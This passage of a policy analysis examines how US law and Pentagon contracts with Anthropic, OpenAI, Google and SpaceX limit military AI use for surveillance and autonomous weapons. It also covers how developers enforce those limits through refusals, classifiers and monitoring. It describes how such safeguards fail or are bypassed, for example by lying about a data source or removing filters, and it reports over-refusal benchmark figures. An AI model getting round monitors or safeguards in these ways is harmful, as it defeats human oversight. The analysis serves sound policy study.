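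Commanders' legal responsibility also depends on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If the officers who planned the strike on the school in Minab relied on outdated records in good faith, their mistake would not automatically be a war crime, though a failure to check the records could still breach the duty to take precautions. A contract that limits AI to lawful use therefore does little to prevent honest errors, which are a large part of the risk when software speeds up targeting.

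### Surveillance and the data-broker gap

Three bodies of rules govern most surveillance by US national security agencies:

- The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant for a search. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for records they hand to a business, such as a bank or phone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it made an exception and required a warrant when police obtain a week or more of someone's phone location history from a carrier. The court said it was not ruling on collection for national security.
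- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires orders from a special court for electronic surveillance inside the United States aimed at foreign powers and their agents. Under Section 702, added in 2008, agencies can collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without an individual order for each target. Americans who write to those foreigners have their messages collected too.
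- Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs most collection abroad that the 1978 act does not reach. No court approves it. Agencies follow procedures that the attorney general has signed off.

Collection under the executive order can be enormous, and it includes Americans' data that happens to travel overseas. In a brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT cite press reports from 2013 and 2014 that the National Security Agency was gathering nearly 5 billion phone location records a day and nearly 200 million text messages.

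None of the three clearly stops an agency from buying data. Phone apps and websites record where people go and what they read, and commercial brokers compile and sell the records. A 1986 federal law restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government without legal process, but it does not cover most brokers. The Pentagon's manual for intelligence work treats information that anyone can buy as publicly available.

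The Pentagon buys such data. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in a 2021 memo that it had bought location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It kept the data in a separate database, which staff could search with internal approval but without a warrant. Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, which lets users draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and trace where else a phone has been. The military also acquired data from a company whose code was in a Muslim prayer app and several dating apps. Several Pentagon agencies, including the National Security Agency, bought records that can reveal people's web browsing.

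The agencies argue that any company or foreign government can buy the same records, so a ban would leave American analysts knowing less than their rivals. They also point to internal safeguards, though these depend on the agencies following their own rules. The Defense Intelligence Agency said it had granted permission to search its American location data only five times in those two and a half years, and the intelligence agencies adopted a common policy for sensitive commercial data in 2024.

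The shortage of analysts has also limited surveillance, but AI weakens that safeguard. The location data that agencies buy often comes without names. An AI system can match a location trail to a person, add browsing records and social media posts, and do the same for millions of people. The ACLU and CDT say datasets that once took dozens of analysts weeks or months to analyze now take moments. The groups filed the brief in support of Anthropic, but their account of the purchases rests largely on the government's own memos and letters. They are right that an agency could combine steps that are each probably legal into what most people would call mass domestic surveillance.

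Trump's June memorandum leaves the gap open. It bars national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but an approved purchase from a data broker is neither unauthorized nor unlawful. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays lip service to civil liberties.

### AI laws that exempt the military

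The EU AI Act is the most extensive AI law in force anywhere, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is a public body or a private company. The main reasons legislators gave were that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law already governs the conduct of war.

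The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. It still applies to a system sold for both civilian and military purposes, and to a defence system once a police force adopts it. A frontier developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe therefore has to meet the act's duties for such models, even if an army is among its customers. But the act does not regulate what the army does with a purely military version.

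South Korea's AI law and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI have similar exemptions. In the United States, the White House's rules for federal agencies' use of AI do not cover national security systems. NSPM-11 ordered a separate policy for those systems and a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the rules. It also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject and its attached guidance, which included a list of prohibited uses. Nguyen and Horowitz note in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that NSPM-11 makes the military chain of command, not outside regulators, accountable for AI.

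### Bills in Congress

Congress came closest to changing this through its annual defence bill. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee, with its Republican majority's agreement, adopted rules drawn largely from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the main provisions:

- The directive's test of human judgment and its review process would become law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop them on its own.
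- Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, step in and shut it off, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets.
- The Pentagon would log failures and near misses in a central repository.
- AI could not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The rules would still allow fully autonomous weapons, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. They would assign the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. They also contain weaker protections against domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills. The House version mostly told the Pentagon to update its own policy.

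On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House released its own version the same day and that the two still differed, so the Senate's rules were not yet law.

Other proposals would go further. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. Another bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4697, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement. Because of the "or", this definition is much broader than the directive's and could cover a weapon that finds targets on its own but waits for permission to fire. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a "five-second rule" to give operators at least a few seconds to think before approving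 a strike, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*.

On bulk data, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have barred agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to get.

The Pentagon is working to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command partly operational by October 2027. Creating such a command requires authorization from Congress. But according to a Pentagon memo quoted by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

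### International talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons since 2014 but still have not agreed on a definition. The current group of experts had until the end of 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, but its resolutions on the subject are not binding. In November 2025 its disarmament committee backed one by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict, but no such treaty exists.

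The United States and China have made some progress bilaterally, mostly through statements. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in writing. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In its own account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control. No joint text from the talks records the agreement Bessent described, so neither side has committed itself to a definition of "involved" or to inspection.

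### What developers have asked for

Anthropic has made the most specific complaint about surveillance law. In his February statement, Amodei argued that AI-driven mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up, citing warrantless purchases of Americans' movement and browsing records as an example. A month earlier, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he suggested new civil liberties legislation or even a constitutional amendment. He also wanted the world to treat some offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity.

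Google and OpenAI have mostly presented their limits on military use as company commitments or contract terms. But the 2018 pledge that Musk, Hassabis and Google DeepMind signed also called on governments to adopt strong international laws against lethal autonomous weapons. The signatories said they were setting their own standard because those laws did not exist.

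## What the contracts with the US Department of War allow

US law does not ban autonomous weapons or clearly stop agencies from buying Americans' data, so a developer that wants to rule out either use must get the Pentagon to agree to that in its contract. Outsiders can read only parts of those contracts. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreement for classified work, journalists have reported some of Google's wording, and the Pentagon has released older agreements with many passages blacked out.

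### The July 2025 prototype agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The office described the work only broadly, as developing AI agents for a variety of missions.

The Intercept sued under freedom of information law and obtained over 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on what future models might do, and join its staff in simulated crises. In return, they could receive test data and briefings on military operations, threats and plans. Google also agreed to brief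 the Pentagon on how US adversaries use AI.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, told The Intercept that these terms cast doubt on the red lines Anthropic and OpenAI announced later. The contracts list "autonomous systems" among the areas in which the companies would help refine their models. The phrase alone is weak evidence, because an autonomous system could be a supply truck or a program that defends a network.

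Under another term, the companies forecast the dangers of their own products for the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected to this as a conflict of interest. The developers know their models best, so their forecasts could be useful, but the Pentagon would need someone else to check them.

According to Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Anthropic's award was an "other transaction", an agreement that falls outside the standard federal contracting rules. Ordinary federal contracts come with default clauses and a set process for disputes, but in an other transaction a company has only the protections it negotiates.

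Anthropic's limits on military use came from a special usage policy. The Pentagon got Claude mainly through other companies' platforms, and those companies had accepted the policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats the policy's contents as undisputed. By January 2026 the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This confirms Amodei's account of the contracts and shows that the military's terms were much broader than those on Anthropic's public help page.

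### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made this demand general policy in an AI strategy memorandum dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

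Hegseth also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, reads this as covering technical limits as well as contract terms. On that reading, the department would also object to a filter that blocks lawful requests.

His main argument was speed. He wanted new models available to troops within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how reliably a model does what people intend.) A standard term is also practical for a buyer with many suppliers, because its staff do not have to remember a different list of banned uses for each model.

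The memorandum also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Those would include Directive 3000.09, although Hegseth did not single it out.

The same approach may spread beyond the military. Tillipman notes that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's discretionary policies.

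### OpenAI's first text

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026 and published excerpts the next day. The excerpts start with a general permission for the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that the added conditions barely limit this permission. The Pentagon decides its own operational requirements, and nobody has established which protocols count.

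The weapons clause bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban therefore applies only where another rule already requires human control, and no statute does. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the US government says does not mean manual control. The department could argue that no current rule "requires human control", in which case the clause would forbid nothing. OpenAI could reply that the clause must refer to the directive's test, since the clause would otherwise be pointless. That reading is more natural, but it still lets the department decide what is appropriate.

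The model also may not take over other high-stakes decisions if the same laws and policies require a person to approve them. OpenAI's announced red line is a flat ban on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The published clause, however, does not prevent a model from assigning a citizen a score if no law or policy requires a person to approve it.

The next sentence cites Directive 3000.09 (dated 25 January 2023) for the rule that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass rigorous testing. Howard and Versweyveld read this as a description of an existing rule, not a promise. A court might disagree, because the sentence says "must" and appears in a signed contract. But even if the sentence is binding, it requires only testing, and a weapon can pass its tests and still choose targets without human involvement.

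The text requires intelligence work with "private information" to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the main surveillance statutes, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives that require a foreign intelligence purpose. It also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of "U.S. persons", which roughly means citizens and permanent residents. It allows domestic policing only where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops for law enforcement, and other laws permit it.

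Critics quickly found two gaps. Techdirt argued that the government considers surveillance constrained if it follows any rules, and nearly all official surveillance follows some. The words "private information" were a bigger problem because, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they would have left location, browsing and financial records from data brokers available for analysis.

Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, told a user on X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to collect or analyse commercial data at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) calls this false, and the evidence supports this. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* recounts that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' phone locations and argued in a memo that it needed no warrant. Mulligan's answer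 suggests that OpenAI may have accepted a lawful-use contract while overestimating what the law forbids.

In the version of the agreement dated 27 February that The Intercept obtained, the Pentagon blacked out the entire section headed "System Oversight". A readable clause provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, and help personnel use the system. OpenAI presents its staff "in the loop" as a safeguard, but this clause gives them a support role and no power to stop anything. The blacked-out section could contain such a power.

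### The March additions

The deal provoked a backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. Altman asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to rework the terms, and on 2 March OpenAI published two additions.

Under the first provision, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals, consistent with applicable laws. Under the second, the Pentagon "understands" this limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including through the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The two sides had not yet formally signed the wording when Axios reported it.

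The additions are a clear improvement because they explicitly mention purchased data. They also go further than OpenAI's own red line in one respect, since they are not limited to "mass" surveillance. On a plain reading, they bar an analyst from using OpenAI's models to track even one American through a data broker's records.

The main doubts concern the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Intelligence agencies describe information about Americans as "incidental" when they gather it while looking for something else, even if they fully expect to get it. The digital rights group EFF calls "deliberate" a red flag for this reason. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of the Muslim prayer app whose location data the military bought. The app had 98 million users, so if just 1% were American, the military would have had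 the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking anyone.

Laperruque also points out that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching data it already holds. The word "use" in the March text makes that reading harder to defend, but the published excerpt does not define "tracking", "monitoring" or "surveillance". Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" may nullify the prohibition unless the contract has a definition or procedure that covers foreseeable incidental results.

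OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the services. This could matter more than the wording about intent, because those agencies hold some of the largest collections of data. But OpenAI has not published a clause excluding them, and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept he did not believe the contract contained one. Carson is not a neutral observer, because he co-founded a political fundraising group partly funded by Anthropic. Even if the exclusion is binding, Laperruque asks what would stop an excluded agency from getting another part of the Pentagon to run the searches for it.

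These terms help explain why the Pentagon accepted two limits from OpenAI that look like the same two it had just refused from Anthropic. Tillipman argues that the real difference is who interprets them. Anthropic wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself, whereas OpenAI's limits mostly refer to laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets first, and often alone. OpenAI's limits still have some value, because an illegal use would also break the contract and give the company grounds to end it. But OpenAI would have to find out about the use and convince others that it was illegal.

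### The claim that the contract freezes today's rules

OpenAI says that even if laws or policies change, use of its systems "must still remain aligned with the current standards reflected in the agreement". Such changes are a real possibility, because President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and review it every year. Asked on X which words in the agreement protect against them, Mulligan pointed to the weapons paragraph and said OpenAI had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

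OpenAI's published excerpt does not fix the law as it stood at signing. Its only date is in the sentence about testing. The weapons clause refers to what law or policy "requires" without giving a date, which ordinarily means what it requires when the system is used. The excerpt also has no "freezing clause", which Howard and Versweyveld note lawyers use to fix the law at signing, mostly in international investment agreements.

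They also cite *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). In the 1980s, regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished that treatment. The banks' contracts required them to comply with "all applicable" laws. The Supreme Court held that this included laws passed later, though the government could still owe damages for breaking its promise.

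Howard and Versweyveld also argue that even an explicit freezing clause might not bind the government, because an agency cannot sign away Congress's power to make law. This part is less convincing, because even if Congress or the Pentagon allowed a new kind of autonomous weapon, nobody would have to run it on OpenAI's models. The Pentagon could promise to keep those models within the 2023 rules without limiting Congress's powers, just as it had used Claude under restrictions tighter than the law. OpenAI could in principle have asked for such a promise. Its excerpt does not contain one, and only the full contract could show whether another clause does.

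### Google's amendment

Google agreed terms for classified work in April 2026 as an amendment to its existing contract. The text is not public, and most of what is known about it comes from a report in The Information. Reuters summarised that report in The Jerusalem Post but could not verify it. A Pentagon official confirmed to the Washington Examiner that the agreement includes the "lawful use" language.

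In the reported text, the parties agree that Google's system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the country or for autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets. The sentence ends with the condition "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement also gives Google no right "to control or veto" lawful government decisions.

On its face, Google's weapons wording covers more than OpenAI's, because it mentions target selection and applies whether or not another rule requires human control. But it uses "should not", which normally expresses an expectation rather than the duty that "shall not" would create. Axios reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the terms as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google's sentence is also ambiguous, because the condition about human oversight could apply to surveillance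 as well as to weapons. If it does, the contract would not discourage mass surveillance that a person supervised.

Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. OpenAI's published text does not resolve what happens if a filter blocks something lawful. The Pentagon could cite its right to use the system for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI could cite its control of the filter. The Pentagon had tried to settle this in advance by asking for "minimal refusal rates" in what both sides call a draft, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

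Google defends the arrangement as a responsible way to support national security, saying it sells the military access to commercial models on industry-standard terms. That describes the product fairly, but Google also helps the military adjust the filters on request, which it does not normally do for customers.

### SpaceX and the other May 2026 agreements

Even less is known about the agreements the Pentagon announced on 1 May. It named seven companies that morning and added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The only contractual language in the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* is that the companies will deploy their technology for "lawful operational use".

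SpaceX was one of the eight. Its xAI business had already agreed in February to put Grok on classified systems. Neither agreement's text is public. In July Warren asked Hegseth for the full language of all eight agreements. She also asked whether the terms were identical, how xAI's February deal differed, and whether OpenAI's February language still applied in May. Without answers, outsiders can't be sure that OpenAI's published clauses are still in force.

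The documents that The Intercept obtained on Google and xAI contain no section like OpenAI's "System Oversight". That is weak evidence that the two companies' contracts lack one, because the Pentagon had not yet handed over their agreements for classified networks.

These terms now cover more of the military's work than they did in the spring. In September, Vincent reported that the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

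### Two test cases

The table shows the differences in two cases. In the first, a military command buys Americans' phone location records to track people. In the second, a drone picks its own targets. The table assumes that each use is otherwise lawful.

| Terms | What outsiders can read | Buying location records | A drone that picks its own targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's requested exceptions | Public summary in a court order | Barred if the tracking amounts to mass surveillance | Barred |
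| OpenAI, 28 February | Public excerpt; other parts redacted | Probably allowed | Allowed unless a rule requires human control |
| OpenAI, 2 March | Public additions, but no signed copy | Deliberate tracking barred; bulk analysis unclear | Same as 28 February |
| Google, April | Press reports | Discouraged if it is mass surveillance, but not clearly barred | Discouraged without "appropriate" human oversight, but not clearly barred |
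| SpaceX, February and May | No contract text | Allowed | Allowed |

Suppose the command buys a month of location records for an American city, and an analyst asks a model which phones were at a protest and where their owners live. The Supreme Court has limited location tracking, and in June 2026 it extended those limits to shorter periods. But in the agencies' view, the limits apply only when the government forces a company to hand over records, as Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains. The command would still need a lawful mission, but a claimed link to a foreign group might provide one.

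OpenAI's first contract text would probably not have prevented the use of bought data to follow protesters home, because its limits covered only "private information". The March additions cover this, because it is deliberate tracking with bought data.

The answer changes if the analyst is looking for foreign agents and asks the model to sort everyone in the city by their movements. The model would process the same records and could produce the same profiles, but the department could call the Americans' data incidental. Anthropic's exception covers this case better, because it concerns the scale of the surveillance and not the analyst's purpose. The Pentagon seems to have understood it that way. According to a New York Times report cited by Techdirt, the last unresolved issue in the talks with Anthropic was the Pentagon's wish to collect and analyse commercial bulk data.

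If the command tracked a single American, the result would be reversed. Tracking one person is not mass surveillance, so Anthropic's exception would not apply and only the law would govern the tracking, while OpenAI's March text would forbid it. Google's wording also refers to mass surveillance. Even where that wording applies, the department could decide that the search was lawful and go ahead, and Google could not veto it.

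In the drone case, the aircraft sends video to a data centre, where a model chooses a vehicle and orders the attack without anyone approving it. Anthropic's exception rules this out. Under OpenAI's text, the department could argue that Directive 3000.09 allows such a weapon after testing and senior review, and that the clause therefore does not apply. The March additions deal only with surveillance.

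OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, and its main answer is that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that a model in the cloud can steer a drone just as a distant human pilot does. That is correct, although jamming or a slow connection would make such a drone unreliable against a capable enemy. The cloud restriction makes some autonomous weapons impractical, but it would not prevent a drone steered from the cloud from working where the connection is good.

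Google's wording describes the drone more directly, because the model is selecting targets. The argument would be about whether an officer who launches the drone and watches a screen provides "appropriate" oversight, and the department would judge that first. Tillipman warns that a contractor who disagrees with the government usually gets a ruling only months or years after the disputed use.

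## How a developer can enforce limits on military use

A contractual limit has little practical force unless the developer can find out when a customer breaks it and respond. For ordinary customers, developers rely on several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists training the model to behave as intended, blocking some requests, and monitoring use. Developers call the technical safeguards around a deployed model its safety stack. Military customers often get a stack with fewer safeguards, and on classified networks the developer may not be able to see whether it works.

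### Trained refusals

Developers train their models to refuse some requests. This behaviour is part of the model, so it works even on a network that the developer cannot monitor.

Two 2026 benchmarks found very different refusal rates on military questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. DeepSeek R1 answered about 67% of them, Claude 4.5 Opus 39% and GPT-5.2 4%. But in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tests models on military doctrine, no model refused more than 1.7% of the questions.

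The choice of questions probably explains most of the gap. The veterans wrote realistic questions they expected a model to classify as unsafe. FitzGerald and the other researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and wants them never to refuse. But even in *ARMOR 2025*, the few refusals tended to concern serious matters, such as when troops may attack or how they must treat detainees.

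Refusals depend on what a request looks like, which is a poor guide to whether the use is acceptable. A model may refuse to explain a terrorist tactic to a soldier who has to defend against it, then help sort a table of phone locations with no sign that they belong to Americans. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* describes a leaked memo about the deal in which Amodei made this argument. A model cannot detect whether a human will review its output or where its data came from, and a user can get around a refusal by lying about the data. Amodei called such safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. The percentages are a competitor's guess, but the argument is sound and applies equally to Claude.

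### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Armed forces have a legitimate reason to want fewer refusals. How far OpenAI agreed to reduce them is unclear, because the government has given contradictory accounts of a document it released to The Intercept under freedom of information law.

The document, labelled P00003, is a version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract. It required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

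OpenAI says it never accepted the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appears to be an earlier Pentagon draft and that the department removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the files it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after the reporters contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

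The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI agreed to supply one. The February contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the Pentagon blacked out all the text under it, so outsiders cannot check the denials.

It is also unclear how much the phrase would have changed. Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks it probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean a model that answers questions like the veterans'. According to Fortune (2026), Altman told staff in February that the government would not force OpenAI to make a model perform a task it had refused. That assurance does little to limit military use if OpenAI has already trained the model to refuse almost nothing.

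### Classifiers, filters and monitoring

A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that reads requests and answers and estimates how likely they are to break a rule. The system can then block the answer or alert a person. Developers can update classifiers without retraining the main model. Monitoring can also pick up suspicious patterns across many requests, such as 10,000 questions about the locations of phones in one American city, any one of which may look harmless.

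Filters outside the model are also easier to remove than trained behaviour. In the veterans' test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank response about 13% of the time. FitzGerald and colleagues attribute the blank responses to such filters and think Anthropic could remove them fairly easily for a military customer. Google has agreed to help adjust its filters when the government asks.

Classifiers can also check only what passes through the model. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* cites a source familiar with the companies' Pentagon talks, who told The Verge that a classifier could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to strike. The source added that OpenAI's classifiers would not be allowed to block a use the government considers legal. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards.

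According to Amodei's memo, Palantir offered both Anthropic and OpenAI a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses. Amodei dismissed the offer as a way to placate unhappy employees. A person familiar with OpenAI's plans told The Information that the company was not working with Palantir on Pentagon projects.

### What classified networks hide

Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, and users need a security clearance and a reason to see any particular information on them. Armed forces use these networks for work including mission planning and weapons targeting, according to The Star's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

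The military has good reasons to keep the developer out of its systems. A list of the buildings analysts have been asking about could reveal an operation before it starts, and a connection to the company would give spies a way in. But this isolation also prevents the developer from monitoring the uses its red lines are meant to prevent.

The best public evidence on this concerns Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that the Pentagon began using in March 2025. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out how much control Anthropic had over them:

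- Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. It cannot read the prompts or see directly how the military uses the model.
- A safeguard gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The safeguard cannot block anything or change the model's behaviour.
- Once the model is in place, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down.
- The usage policy is "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

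Much of this comes from a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business. The company had an interest in describing itself as powerless, because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to sabotage military systems. In April, Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The government had strong reason to disprove Ramasamy's account but offered no evidence against it.

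Anthropic kept some influence over what it delivered. Engineers cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software, so each new version has to replace the old one completely. Anthropic could train stricter behaviour into a new version, but the Pentagon tests every model first and could keep the old one.

OpenAI says its own arrangement is stronger. In its February announcement, it wrote that its setup would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, because OpenAI would run and update classifiers itself. It also said that other laboratories had weakened their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's findings largely support that description in the case of Claude Gov, but they do not cover OpenAI's system.

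OpenAI's claim is technically plausible, because employees with clearances could run classifiers inside a classified data centre and read the alerts there. But The Decoder reported that Connie LaRossa, who leads the company's US national security policy, said days after the announcement that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". The company had three months to settle the technical details. The contract's oversight section is still blacked out, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI's staff may read individual prompts, see only totals, or see nothing.

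Even full access to the prompts would not be enough to verify compliance with every red line. If an analyst uploads a table of phone locations, OpenAI may need the Pentagon to say where the data came from. It may also need the Pentagon to say whether an officer approved a strike.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model after training and rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Companies already use the basic technology for fifteen of the twenty commercially, so the main difficulty is that the customer controls the system, which better classifiers would not change.

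### Cloud hosting and autonomous weapons

If a model stays in a data centre, the customer has to send requests to it, and the data centre's operator, which may not be the developer, can log those requests or cut off access. US intelligence agencies have handled classified material in Amazon's cloud under a partnership that began in 2013, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Google says it gives the Pentagon access to its commercial models "including on Google infrastructure" (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*). That wording does not rule out the use of other companies' data centres.

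OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board. The table shows whether that holds for the steps of a drone attack.

| Step | Does the drone need its own model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching images and messages for possible targets | No | This can happen in a data centre hours or days earlier |
| Ranking targets and assigning weapons | No | Planners usually do this before launch |
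| Turning a commander's words into orders for a swarm | Usually not | The commander needs a link to the drones anyway |
| Deciding to attack | Only if the link fails | A data centre can send the order |
| Following a moving target through jamming | Yes | The drone has lost contact with the data centre |
| Steering the final approach | Usually | Corrections have to be almost instant |

Most of the steps that need a model on the drone don't need a frontier model. Transformer notes that drones of the kind used in Ukraine often carry a small vision model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, while everything else happens in the cloud. A military could therefore use OpenAI's model, running only in the cloud, to choose a target without human approval, and another company's vision model to guide the drone to it.

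OpenAI's models are already part of one such project. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that the company joined a team in the drone swarm contest that Google left, and that OpenAI's models were to translate the voice commands. A person still gives the command in that design, which shows that a frontier model can help operate a swarm without choosing the targets. The project is therefore not evidence that OpenAI has crossed its red line.

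Missile defence is a harder case for OpenAI's argument. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with the companies, told Pirate Wires that AI might distinguish a warhead from a decoy and choose which weapon to fire. The radars and launchers could be on the ground and connected to a data centre, and a person might have only seconds to intervene. Such a system could be fully autonomous without any model on the interceptor. Many people would accept it because it shoots at missiles. Michael said Anthropic was open to the idea.

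The Pentagon's talks with Anthropic had also produced a proposal to keep Claude in the cloud and out of weapons. Anthropic rejected it because it saw the line between cloud and device as "less a wall and more of a gradient", according to Hvylya, which cites The Atlantic. Anthropic's position is the stronger one on autonomous weapons in general, although cloud hosting rules out one important kind, a drone that carries OpenAI's model and keeps hunting after it loses contact.

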